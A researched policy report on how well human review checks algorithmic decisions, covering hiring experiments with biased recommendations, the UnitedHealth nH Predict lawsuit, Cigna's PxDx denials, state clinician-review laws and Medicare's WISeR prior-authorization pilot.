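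The same result eases the concern that accurate advice could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more consistently. Suppose a man would complete six tasks and a woman seven, and an employer hires a woman only if she seems at least two tasks better. With accurate advice, the employer hires the man. Without it, the employer might guess five tasks for the man and eight for the woman, and hire the woman. The experiment found no clear sign that better information increased discrimination in this way.

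### A bias that no single file reveals

A careful and unprejudiced reviewer can still miss a bias, because it may exist only in the totals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. In each group, 50 are strong candidates, 30 are borderline and 20 are unsuitable. The system rejects all the unsuitable candidates, plus 10 of the borderline men and 20 of the borderline women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
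| Unsuitable, rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Borderline, rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 40 |

Each of these 70 files describes an unsuitable or borderline candidate. Every rejection is therefore defensible, and the recruiter approves them all, even though women are a third more likely than men to be rejected. If five recruiters share the work equally, each sees about eight rejected women and six rejected men, which is too small a difference for anyone to infer a bias.

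Even the company's totals would not show whether the system treats the two groups differently, because a system that treated them alike would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in rates, the company would need about 350 applicants from each group. It would also need to know each applicant's group, as Amsterdam did when it tested its welfare model.

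The participants in the American experiment had even less evidence for judging whether the system was biased, because each saw only one scenario with completely one-sided advice. A system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both from the same group a third of the time. Wilson and colleagues point out that people in an earlier hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, relied less on recommendations once they noticed a bias.

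But the European professionals knew about the bias, and followed the discriminating model as often as the fair one. This may be because reviewers can know a system is biased without knowing which recommendations to reject. In the example above, the system turned down ten more borderline women than men, but nothing in the 20 women's files shows which ten should have gone through. The company would have to reconsider all the borderline candidates by the same standard, or fix the system. Reviewers can correct errors such as a misread qualification by checking individual files, but someone has to count the results to find a difference in rates.

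That person should count final decisions as well as recommendations. An auditor who tested only the European study's fair model would have found that it ignored nationality, but would have missed German professionals' own preferences.

### Why the experiments disagree about deference

The two groups of reviewers differed in too many ways for anyone to identify a single cause. The Europeans worked in the relevant professions, earned more if they chose well, and knew how their model treated gender and nationality. They had also just stated their own preferences, which may have made them more willing to rely on them. The Americans worked under a time limit for fixed pay and reviewed nearly interchangeable candidates.

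In real court decisions in Dane County, seeing a risk score's recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them by only about five percentage points. This is closer to the European result, and suggests that professionals who have other information and their own views may defer less than online participants do. Lower deference doesn't make a biased system safe, since even weak advice affected who got chosen in the European study.

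### Remedies and their effects

To test a bias exercise, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take the implicit association test before screening résumés and the rest take it afterwards. For high-status jobs, those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a drop of about the same size in preference for them for low-status jobs.

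The evidence is thin for the researchers' view that this is a promising way to make people more resilient to biased AI. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect was also averaged over all the scenarios, including those without advice, so it shows a change in whom people favoured rather than a fall in how often they followed the system. Even at face value, 13 points is about a third of the 41-point shift that one-sided recommendations of white candidates caused in high-status jobs.

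The European study warned people about the discriminating model's bias, but they followed that model no less than the fair one. The study could not fully test the effect of warnings, because everyone who used the discriminating model received one. Changing the model worked better. People who used the fair version showed no overall gender preference, although German professionals still preferred German applicants.

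Guidance from the employer might help too. In follow-up interviews, thirteen volunteers from the European experiment asked for clearer rules on when to override a recommendation. They also generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer's instructions could therefore strongly affect their decisions, for better or worse, but the researchers did not test any.

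The two experiments also did not test hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has made a first judgment. This should at least ensure that the reviewer forms an independent opinion before the system can influence it. If recruiters recorded a choice, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds, the employer could also count how often women or minority candidates lost an interview because of the system. The drawback is that this takes extra time, and many employers bought the system to save time.

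### Low stakes and little field evidence

Neither experiment closely resembles a real hiring decision. In the American experiment, ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes regardless of whom they chose. In the European experiment, the applicants were real people, but the job was adding up numbers for a wage of €4.30. A recruiter who followed the discriminating model would have earned only about 84 cents more.

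It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. Real recruiters have to work with the people they hire and can face discrimination claims, so they may check recommendations more carefully. But they may also have a larger workload and a manager who expects them to use the software, which could make them check less carefully. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, although they already argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

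Few studies have compared the fairness of people, algorithms and the two together, according to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) makes this comparison for gender bias in recruiting.

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, reported by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in 2023. In these experiments, using AI helped close the gender gap, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs about the candidates. It also made women more willing to apply, because they expected fairer treatment from AI. Researchers cannot detect this effect on applications in experiments where they choose the candidates themselves.

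## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: the promise that clinicians decide

Researchers in the hiring experiments could count how often reviewers followed the software. A patient whose insurer stops paying for care doesn't have that information, and may not know that software was involved. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota, elderly patients and their families allege that an algorithm ended their cover for nursing care. UnitedHealth had told them in writing that clinicians make these decisions. The court has not yet ruled on whether the company kept that promise, but has ordered it to hand over documents that could show how the decisions were made.

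Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, states as fact that an algorithm determined Lokken was done. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation that it used the algorithm to end his coverage. It admits that hospital records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover his care after the denial.

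### Care after hospital, and a forecast of its length

Post-acute care is the nursing and rehabilitation people need after a hospital stay. Much of it takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or therapy. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, covers a stay there only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Someone who could manage with therapy at home three times a week doesn't qualify.

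Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the Medicare benefits. Medicare pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so a shorter stay in a nursing facility saves the insurer money. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private plans partly because they would be better at controlling costs. Some of the savings from shorter stays are legitimate, since a patient who no longer needs daily care is not entitled to it.

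UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth to manage post-acute care in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. By Potter's account, naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they may regain, how intensive their therapy should be, how likely they are to return to hospital, what help they will need afterwards and where similar patients went when they left.

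Such a forecast is useful for planning. Suppose 100 earlier patients resembled Lokken and half of them went home within 17 days. A nurse could sensibly plan to have a walking frame and home help ready by day 17. But that would be a bad day to stop paying, because the other half needed longer. The forecast doesn't show which half Lokken belongs to, so someone has to examine him to find out.

### Two accounts of who decides

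UnitedHealth says a person makes every coverage decision. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. A coordinator can approve care but can't refuse it. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. These are doctors who train for eight to twelve weeks and apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. According to the company, only they can deny care, and they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. As described, this goes further than the White House's Blueprint, because a person makes the approvals too.

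The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used an AI model it knew was usually wrong to override patients' doctors. Much of the allegation rests on reporting by the health news outlet STAT. Potter writes that, according to internal documents, naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm had projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

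A target like that could leave doctors with little authority in practice. If a coordinator has ten patients with a forecast of 17 days each, the total is 170 days and the margin is 1.7 days. If one patient needs an extra week, which is about four times the margin, the coordinator would have to cut more than five days in total from the other nine stays to meet the target. The target would matter even if no doctor looked at a forecast, because coordinators choose which cases the doctors see.

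UnitedHealth's own account also gives the software a larger role than its denial suggests. Coordinators use nH Predict to help them set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, though the company says the coordinator's clinical judgement determines the schedule. The schedule can affect the result because each review is another chance to end someone's cover wrongly. If that risk were 10% per review, a patient with three reviews over three weeks would have a 27% chance of losing cover by mistake, and a patient with seven would have a 52% chance, even though a clinician made every decision. The company also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before entering a facility, which implies that they used it there before.

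### How a brochure became the basis of the case

The families sued in November 2023 under several state laws. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on how Medicare plans decide on coverage (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. Both depend on the "evidence of coverage", the document that tells members what their plan includes. It described claim decisions as the work of "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The plaintiffs, quoted in Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, said it did not mention artificial intelligence.

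The company asked the judge to reconsider. Its lawyers argued in UnitedHealth Group's *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that this wording tracks a Medicare regulation, so the contract claims should be dismissed with the others. If the argument had succeeded, federal rules would have required UnitedHealth to have clinicians decide, but members could not have enforced that duty in this lawsuit. Judge Tunheim refused the request in June 2025 but confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the document's own terms.

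The court therefore has to determine whether clinicians made the decisions, but not whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more care. UnitedHealth frames this as whether the software acted "in place of" doctors, which would be hard to prove if a doctor signed every denial. The plaintiffs say their contract claims cover more than that. Neither the evidence of coverage nor the rulings so far specify how much a forecast can influence a decision before the doctor is no longer the one making it.

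In 2026 the two sides also argued over damages. The plaintiffs say everyone in these plans overpaid, because a plan in which an algorithm decides is worth less than one in which clinicians do. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages over a price that a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers objected that the company had missed the deadline by more than a year. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine failed because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator, so what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict may become important. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry*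 (2026).

No court has yet allowed the families to represent other members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and set a timetable under which the case would be ready for trial in about December 2027. When Elkins allowed the new defence, she extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest, so a trial could come later.

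### The disclosure order of 9 March 2026

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced about 55,000 pages in legal discovery, but it resisted many of the plaintiffs' requests. On 9 March Elkins signed the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which settled the dispute in seven parts.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training on claims for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017; documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Documents on compliance with general medical standards; policies for two other kinds of facility |
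| Development | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its purpose was to supplant doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Material on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
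| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People | Staff who helped decide to end cover for 300 members, and everyone who trained colleagues to use nH Predict | Staff involved in all members' cases, who number in the thousands |

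UnitedHealth wanted to exclude everything from before July 2019, when its plans started using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed, because only a comparison with earlier years would show a change in how the company trained, paid or disciplined staff. She accepted the company's argument about the two other kinds of facility, inpatient rehabilitation centres and long-term acute care hospitals, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against a sworn statement that naviHealth did not use nH Predict there.

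The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days, but the company took longer. A judge first extended the deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's report *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the company until 6 May to hand over the names of staff and the material on investigations.

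Under the ruling, the plaintiffs will learn what the software was for and how it works in general, but not its code or rules. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, was therefore only half right to take the ruling as a sign that courts may order insurers to disclose the inner workings of such tools. The public will see only what the parties later file openly or present at a trial.

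### Documents that could show whether doctors decided

Elkins's refusal to order disclosure of the source code is reasonable because the case is about whether clinicians made the decisions. The code might show how nH Predict arrives at a forecast, but not whether a doctor then considered the patient's condition. Courts have ordered disclosure of source code when the accuracy of the software's output was in dispute. Without the data and rules, the plaintiffs can't test whether the forecasts were too short for certain patients, such as those who live alone. But the accuracy of the forecasts wouldn't show whether the company kept its promise that clinicians decide.

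The staff records are probably the most revealing items on the list. If managers marked coordinators down for exceeding the forecast, the coordinators had a reason to send more cases to the doctors, and the doctors may have had a reason to agree. NarxCare's critics described the same pressure on doctors who treat pain. The records could also support UnitedHealth by showing that staff often departed from the forecast without consequences.

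The design documents are weaker evidence about practice. A 2018 presentation that promised to replace doctors' judgement would embarrass the company, but staff may have used the software differently. Projected savings are also ambiguous, because a company can expect to save money by ending stays that patients don't need. The AI Review Board's papers could be more useful. A board that was serious about human consideration would have asked how often clinicians rejected the forecast, and its minutes would show whether it asked and what answer it received.

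The medical directors' workload would also be informative, but UnitedHealth has published staff numbers without the number of referrals. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for patients already in a facility. If each coordinator referred one case a day, the 122 medical directors would have about 12 cases each, or roughly 40 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If each coordinator referred five, a director would have about eight minutes per case, not counting any prior authorization work.

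The records of individual patients are still needed. UnitedHealth has agreed to provide a sample, and an expert could compare the forecast length of each stay with the date on which cover ended. Good forecasts and good doctors should often agree, so patients whose condition changed after the forecast would be more informative than a close match overall. Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for 100 people, and 30 of them then catch an infection that slows their recovery. If doctors are deciding, those 30 should keep their cover for longer than the other 70. If cover ends around day 17 for both groups, the decisions are following the forecast, even if doctors sign them.

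### The Senate's figure on denials

Elkins cited an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict.

That is a large change, and Elkins was right to treat it as a reason for disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm denied care. The rates are for prior authorization, while the central allegation in Lokken's case is about cutting short a stay that had already begun. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization. naviHealth brought new staff, training and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have raised the rate. 2020 is also a poor baseline because insurers relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic.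 Nor does a higher denial rate show how many denials were wrong.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The most quoted number in the case is the complaint's "90% error rate". Potter explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. One can infer almost nothing from these two figures about how often the denials were wrong.

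Out of 10,000 denials, an appeal rate of 0.2% would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. Researchers did the same kind of calculation for defendants in Dane County whose behaviour without bail nobody could observe, but there were few enough unknown cases to give a useful answer.

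Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 denials, that is roughly 120 appeals and 96 reversals, so the error rate could still be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the 880 unappealed denials were wrong.

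The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, because those with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, and 96 of those 200 patients appeal, compared with 24 of the 800 whose denials are right. If the appeals body gets every case right, it reverses 96 of the 120 appealed denials.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
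| All denials | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Reversed | 96 | 0 | 96 |

The reversal rate is 80%, but the error rate is 20%. The reversal rate could also understate errors, because very ill or confused patients may be the least able to appeal and the most likely to need the care. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Other denials are upheld on appeal even though they are wrong.

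Measuring the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of denials, including those nobody contested. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Doctors and coding experts reviewed a sample from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules. In an earlier report, the inspector general found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The years and the mix of cases differ, but the gap between the two rates is about what one would expect if people mostly appeal when they have a good case.

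If the same 13 per cent share applied to the 3.2 million denials in 2023, more than 400,000 of them would have been for care that Medicare covers. When a second review changes four out of five contested decisions, the insurer should find out what the first reviewer missed. But that reversal rate can't be used as nH Predict's error rate, especially since the industry's figures include denials in which the software played no part.

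### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, another large insurer, also had doctors sign its denials. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs off, often in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They spent about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes a claim.

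Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for certain common, low-cost tests and procedures without using AI. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

The reply has some merit. Computers match codes well, and a doctor who spent five minutes on a mismatch might add nothing. PxDx is also very different from nH Predict, which makes forecasts about people who still need care. But a patient can be left with the bill, and an unusual test is sometimes right for reasons that only the medical file explains. ProPublica found that the doctors did not open these files. A doctor's signature implies that someone with medical training considered the case, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. If Cigna thought the computer's check was enough, it could have said that software had rejected the claim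 and offered a quick correction.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, according to the entry *declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Potter said the company was still fighting the case in September 2026. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a lawsuit much like Lokken's.

### State laws that require a clinician

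Several state legislatures have responded by requiring a clinician to review denials in which an insurer used AI or similar software. Nine states had this requirement by April 2026, and more have followed. Like the Blueprint, these laws reflect the idea that software may approve care but a person must be responsible for refusing it. They differ in how closely they regulate the software.

California's law, in force since January 2025, is the most detailed of the three best-known ones. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not replace a provider's decision or base its output solely on data about a group, so a forecast from six million other patients could not be the only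 basis for ending someone's care. Insurers must open the software to state inspection, review its performance periodically, and limit how they use patients' data. The law includes a version of nearly all the Blueprint's extra safeguards.

Illinois focuses on the reviewer's expertise. Only a "clinical peer", a professional from the specialty that usually treats the condition or a similar one, may make an adverse decision on medical necessity. A foot surgeon, for example, could not refuse a cancer drug. An insurer that automates part of the review must use objective, evidence-based criteria.

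Texas has the strictest wording. Since September 2025, an insurer's reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", though they can still use one for administrative work and for detecting fraud. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect these systems at any time. The word "partly" clearly rules out a denial that a computer makes and a doctor signs, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only suggests when to review a patient, as UnitedHealth says nH Predict does.

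None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to publish how often clinicians reject the software's output. An insurer could give its doctors so many cases that their reviews become a formality, a criticism Green made of oversight policies in general. California's rule is harder to evade than one that only requires a signature, because an inspector can check whether the doctor opened the patient's history. A state could go further at little cost by collecting data on the time spent per case and auditing a random sample of denials each year.

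### Patients whom state law doesn't reach

These laws would not have protected Lokken, since federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage. Medicare itself requires a doctor or other suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds. In February 2024 it also told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending post-acute care, and that they must reassess the patient first. This is what the families in Minnesota say they were owed, but the guidance came almost two years after Lokken's injury. Medicare has since promised clinician review in its own pilot, which uses AI to screen requests for treatment.

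The larger gap is in employers' health plans. Many big employers are self-insured, meaning they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. About two thirds of American workers with cover through their job are in such plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) lets states regulate insurance but stops them from treating self-insured plans as insurers, so the state laws on AI and denials generally don't apply to them.

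Federal rules fill only part of the gap. When someone in a self-insured plan appeals a denial that involved medical judgement, the plan must consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision. No such rule covers the first decision, so workers are entitled to a clinician's review only if they appeal. In Medicare Advantage, about seven in eight denials are never appealed. Two neighbours in Dallas can carry cards from the same insurer and receive the same denial, but Texas law will protect only the one whose employer bought insurance instead of funding the plan itself.

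## Medicare's WISeR pilot: clinician review of AI-assisted denials

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a six-year pilot in six states for patients in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician has to confirm each refusal, a protection many American workers still lack. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse requests, so the pilot also tests whether human review works when the reviewer's employer profits from a denial.

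### Thirteen services in six states

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the pilot on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It affects about 6.4 million people, according to an estimate cited by AARP, the lobby group for older Americans. Few of them had ever needed permission for a treatment, known as prior authorization. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member, while traditional Medicare made about one for every hundred people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

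The pilot covers 13 services, and the most common is a steroid injection into the spine for back pain. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, the others include implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, bone cement for collapsed vertebrae, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

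CMS explains in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose services that have published coverage rules, can hurt patients who don't need them, and in some cases have a history of fraud or overuse. It left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay. The chosen services are a reasonable place to look for waste, since a patient who gets an unnecessary nerve stimulator has also had unnecessary surgery. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center believe the pilot could save Medicare money.

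One company reviews requests in each state. Virtix Health covers Washington, Innovaccer covers Ohio, Genzeon covers New Jersey and Zyter covers Arizona. According to Courthouse News, the other two companies on CMS's list are Cohere Health and Humata Health, one of which covers Texas and the other Oklahoma.

### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure. A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that normally processes Medicare claims. The company checks that the pilot covers the patient and the treatment, then uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. If a request seems to fail, a clinician must review it before the company can refuse it.

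The company should normally send its decision within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. It has to give detailed reasons in any refusal letter. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

A formal appeal is harder to get. The right to appeal begins only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before treatment, the doctor must tell the patient in writing that Medicare isn't expected to pay. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore has to rely on resubmission. Doctors can also skip prior authorization, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

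The rule about clinicians doesn't cover dismissals. Companies can dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is wrong or the treatment isn't part of the pilot. Innovaccer dismisses about 22% of its cases, according to the slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Dismissals earn a company nothing, and many are probably correct, but a patient whose doctor mistyped a number still has to wait for a new request.

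### What a denial earns

CMS pays the companies only for refusals that stand. It calculates the payment for each one as follows:

payment = usual Medicare spending × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The usual spending is an average for that treatment in the area. CMS subtracts the earlier denial rate, which is the share of such claims that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the company didn't cause those savings. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as accuracy and timeliness.

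Companies earn money for each refusal that stands, but nothing for approvals. If Medicare usually spends $1,000 on a treatment and refused 4% of claims for it in 2025, a company with top scores earns $240 per refusal that stands, and a company with the worst scores earns $216.

Suppose the software has flagged a request, the records are ambiguous and a clinician's time costs $2 a minute. A clinician who studies the file for 15 minutes and approves the request costs the company $30 and earns it nothing. One who glances at the file for five minutes and refuses costs it $10 and earns it $240, unless the doctor gets the refusal reversed. A reversal would cost the company the $240 and perhaps another $30 for a second review. On these figures, wrong refusals would be profitable on average unless doctors got nearly nine in ten of them reversed. That is a very high rate, even though resubmitting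 a request is easier than making a formal appeal.

This money goes to the company, but it could still affect the clinician through a heavy caseload, a target for refusals, or a manager who questions approvals more often than denials. The families suing UnitedHealth allege similar pressure on its staff.

CMS says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that several safeguards discourage wrong refusals. A clinician reviews each refusal, and CMS audits decisions. A company gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins on appeal. CMS can also withhold money from a company that performs badly or remove it from the pilot.

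Some of these safeguards are weaker than they seem. The single payment stops a company from profiting by refusing the same request repeatedly, but the company can still profit by refusing it once. The quality multiplier has little effect, because a company that fell from the best scores to the worst could make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals that stand. Removal from the pilot, which runs until the end of 2031, is a much bigger threat, but CMS doesn't specify an error rate that would lead to it.

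Medicare has other ways to pay for reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that Medicare pays its regional contractors according to what their reviews cost. WISeR companies could get the same fee whether they approve or refuse. They would have less reason to look hard for waste, which is presumably why CMS chose to share the savings. But that approach has drawbacks too. DLA Piper notes that earlier Medicare audits, for which contractors earned contingency fees, led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

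### CMS's letters to four companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. A batch released on 27 October includes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a Newsweek article by Hanson, describes the letters and the replies.

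| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters | It had joined late, and the problems were technical |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None |
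| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | None |

The letters are good evidence of delay and disorder, because they come from the agency that hired the companies and wants the pilot to succeed. They also show that CMS was watching and willing to threaten Innovaccer with the loss of payments. Zyter added that its problems "did not affect the clinical review process". Even if that is true, a doctor who never gets a letter can't correct the request or ask to talk to the reviewer.

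Only the letter to Virtix questions the denials themselves. CMS later made Virtix submit a plan to fix its performance. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS did so because Virtix had missed the three-day limit, and made no finding about the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

According to EFF, an earlier release of about 1,000 pages showed that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer was approving about 80% of cases by August. This gap is large enough that CMS should have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of Virtix's refusals and publish the results, though it doesn't prove that Virtix refused too much. The figures come from different months, and the states may differ in their mix of requests. Companies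 can also refuse requests because of technical errors, which were probably common while doctors were learning the system.

### How much time clinicians have

In May 2026 GAO found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. When a company refuses a request and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare's regional contractor denies the claim. The company's clinician is therefore the last person who can stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect. GAO was deciding a legal question, so its finding doesn't show how carefully clinicians use this authority.

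None of the other published evidence measures that either. CMS's guide sets a maximum time for reaching a decision but no minimum time for the review, so the company could report that a clinician had reviewed every denial however short the reviews were. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 denials would have taken 5,000 hours, or about three months' work for ten full-time clinicians. At 1.2 seconds each, the average ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, one doctor could have signed them all in a day.

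EFF's index and summary of the released records don't include the number of reviewers or the time spent per case. Innovaccer's slides show only the volume of work. The company had logged 45,000 cases since May, had dismissed about 22% and was waiting for records on about 15%. If it refused a fifth of the rest, its clinicians had to review about 80 refusals per working day. Ten clinicians would have had about an hour for each refusal, and two would have had 12 minutes, if they spent no time on approvals. Innovaccer said it had far more cases than it had projected, so it may have planned for too few staff.

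Automation bias is a particular risk here because clinicians mostly see requests that have already failed a first check. Suppose 90 out of 100 flagged requests do break Medicare's rules. A clinician who always agrees with the software will be right 90% of the time, so an audit of overall accuracy may look satisfactory. But the clinician will wrongly refuse all ten patients whose requests met the rules. CMS would learn more by mixing in requests that clearly meet the rules, marking them as failures and counting how many the clinicians approve.

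### The cost of waiting

Human review also delays care for people whose requests deserve approval. Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington who opposes the pilot, published an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals in her state. The hospitals said procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. Her office's report describes these figures in one place as the time to get approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. The University of Washington's medical system said separately that it waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a response and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections.

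Delay is the pilot's best-documented harm so far. Sixteen hospitals in one state can't represent the whole pilot, and they aren't neutral, because hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment. But CMS's own letters confirm long delays in other states, and EFF found a request in the records that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

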